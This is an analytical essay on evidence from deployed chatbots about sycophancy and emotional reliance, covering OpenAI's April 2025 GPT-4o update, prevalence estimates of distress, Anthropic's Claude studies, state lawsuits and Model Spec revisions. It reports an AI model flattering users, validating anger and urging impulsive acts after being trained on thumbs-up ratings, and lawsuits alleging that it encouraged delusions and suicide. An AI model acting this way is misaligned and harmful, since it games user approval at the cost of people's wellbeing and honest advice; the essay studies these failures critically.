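Trials are too small to reveal much about rare harms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, equivalent to one or two people in a trial of 2,000. Records from deployed chatbots cover millions of people, including many who would never volunteer for a study. These records also show what happens when a company changes how it trains a product that people rely on.

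Evidence from deployed chatbots rarely identifies a cause. People choose which chatbot to use and what to tell it, so lonely people may use one heavily even if it did not make them lonely. Developers often change several things in one update and then release it to everyone, which leaves no comparison group. Most of the figures also come from the companies, which decide what to measure and what to publish.

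### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, so it changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

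OpenAI trains its updates with SFT and then RL, using several reward signals for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As in the dementia example, giving weight to a second score can change which reply scores highest overall, even if the first score stays the same.

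In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said only that user feedback probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports training a version without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to isolate its effect. The feedback explanation is still plausible because it matches Shapira and colleagues' mathematical results and what happened when Meta's researchers rewarded "Love" reactions.

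Tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to an impression the testers couldn't quantify, and it launched the update.

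Those numbers were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users measure thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves people better.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should be a better measure than an instant rating, but someone who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for months.

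OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when this happened. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites the episode as an example of a model failing to do so. The episode shows that a commercial reward can damage relational alignment, but it isn't evidence that training for helpfulness reduces expressed empathy, since a model that validates users' doubts and anger may well express more sympathy than before.

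### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a confidant. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that some people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share might have been higher if free users had still been able to select it.

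OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, the model these users missed, at avoiding unhealthy reliance and sycophancy, and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-5.4 on the Goal Displacement Benchmark.

Users' approval of a model and its benefit to them can diverge, but the protests don't show that they did for most of the people who complained. Few of them were in an emergency. Some had built routines around the old model or preferred how it wrote, and a sudden change can upset people even if the replacement is better. Those who protested were also the most attached, and nobody measured how they were doing before or after. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is stronger evidence of a divergence because the researchers assigned the models at random. In that trial, friendlier models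 increased attachment without improving wellbeing.

### Counting conversations about distress and reliance

OpenAI published its first detailed estimates of such conversations in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It worked with mental health experts to write guides that describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad responses look like, and used them to train the model and measure its behaviour. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

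| | Possible psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated test, earlier and updated GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fewer poor responses than GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |

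For suicide and self-harm, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 0.15% of them is 750,000 people.

Even an accurate classifier can overcount rare events. Suppose that 500 in every million users are over-reliant, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 450 people correctly and 1,000 incorrectly, giving a rate of 0.145% when the true rate is 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. It doesn't give the classifier's error rates, so its figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. They also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress.

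The improvement in the model's responses is more convincing because clinicians saw it too. More than 170 contributed, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating replies. But the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier GPT-5 was bound to score poorly. And the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide but doesn't show that 97% of experts would approve of its replies.

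In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them and says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question might help the user understand what is missing elsewhere, but it also keeps the conversation going. A compliance score can't show whether replies like this lead people to see more of their friends.

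OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same update, calls the test score "not_unsafe". The score records whether a reply avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a cold reply could pass as easily as a kind one. On the report's test of factual knowledge, which has about 4,000 short questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Critics of warmth training would predict this kind of decline, but it is small, and the update also changed the model's behaviour on many subjects unrelated to distress, with 12 of 13 safety scores rising. There was no control version, so the decline can't be attributed to a particular part of the training.

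OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with risks that build up slowly. It describes short notes, written by a separate model, that record serious warning signs from earlier conversations. If someone has hinted at suicide one evening, an ordinary-looking question the next day may need a more careful answer. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. It also published no new estimates of how common distress or emotional reliance is.

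In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without these notes. OpenAI presents this as good news because the notes don't spoil everyday conversations. But it also means that a reward based on everyday preferences would have given the company no reason to develop the notes.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

Anthropic has used a model to summarise and classify conversations with its chatbot, Claude, so that researchers can study them without having to read them. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons.

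That low figure could mean that most requests were reasonable, or that Claude was too agreeable. To find out which, someone would have to judge whether each user deserved resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made this kind of judgment about agreement in preference data. Users' language also became slightly more positive by the end of the conversations, but this may simply be because they were saying thank you, and Anthropic didn't follow them afterwards.

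*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined more directly whether conversations with Claude might weaken people's own judgment. Anthropic classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by the risk that Claude would confirm a false belief, replace the user's value judgments with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. An example of the last is a user who sends a partner a message that Claude wrote and later regrets sending it.

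Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted values in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These rates are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly shares of users, who may each have dozens of conversations. They also measure only the potential for distortion, because transcripts seldom record what a person did next.

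Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words or values and regretted it, but people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on sycophantic advice, while these ratings came from real users who had chosen their own subjects. Training on these ratings would reward some of the conversations a developer most needs to prevent.

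Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic couldn't determine why, because its models, its users and what those users were willing to discuss had all changed, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

### The lawsuits by US states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

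These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Individual cases can show that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, but not how often it does so or whether the person would otherwise have been safe. The lawsuits could add to the public evidence if the courts make OpenAI disclose internal tests or records of what it rewarded in training.

### From "Be empathetic" to care

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The version that OpenAI (2025) released the same day had a section headed "Be empathetic", which instructed the model to attend to the user's feelings and needs and to show warmth and gentleness, without pretending to have emotions or to know what the user was going through. In its main example, someone whose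 father died a year ago feels that their friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved reply calls the continuing grief natural, suggests a support group or a project in the father's memory, and offers to listen.

Another section was headed "Be engaging". If a user mentioned that they might watch a film that night, the model was supposed to ask whether they had picked one. Telling them to have fun counted as a mistake, because it suggested that the conversation was over. The model was also supposed to be direct and limit its questions when someone needed help with a task, but the section still encouraged longer casual conversations at a time when OpenAI had no launch test for emotional reliance.

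By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had moved the grief example to a section called "Be responsible", where it asked for a "thoughtful and empathetic approach" and told the model to be mindful of users' trust. Other sections were called "Love humanity" and "Be curious". The company also made some goals more explicit, such as supporting users' relationships with other people and not affirming delusions. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* described that month's changes to ChatGPT as a shift away from an earlier effort to make it more empathetic and human-like.

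OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values in the October 2026 version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This is closer to relational alignment than to expressed empathy, because a model can do all of it without sympathetic wording. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

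| Version | Treatment of empathy | Related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A section of its own, asking for warmth and gentleness | Be engaging; keep casual conversations open |
| October 2025 | Part of being responsible | Support real-world relationships; don't affirm delusions |
| October 2026 | Care for people's circumstances | Support users' own choices; don't guess what they want to hear |

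In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the removal of kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. He has a point, since the February version treated empathy as a way of understanding people as well as a tone of voice. But he also finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The 2025 versions already had rules against flattery and deception, so honesty isn't new, and the documents differ mainly in emphasis.

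A passage that Mowshowitz quotes criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" instead of the user's benefit, and gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. With the tenant's letter about mould, the model would ask whether to soften the tone rather than quietly remove the deadline. You et al. similarly ask models to preserve a person's intention.

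### Whether commercial training rewards empathy

OpenAI has not publicly described a separate reward for empathy, but empathy can still enter the training indirectly. In May 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals included whether replies follow the Model Spec, which then instructed the model to be empathetic, and whether users like the replies. People often like sympathy. The clinicians' ideal responses could also influence the model if OpenAI trains on them. Meta's tests of a reward for "Love" reactions are a rare public example of a commercial developer measuring how such a signal affects live users.

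The April 2025 update showed that the weights matter more than the list. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether it rewards an accurate response to someone's situation or mostly a sympathetic tone. The written rules are a poor substitute because, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. The company says it is testing new ways to teach models the five values and will report the results later.
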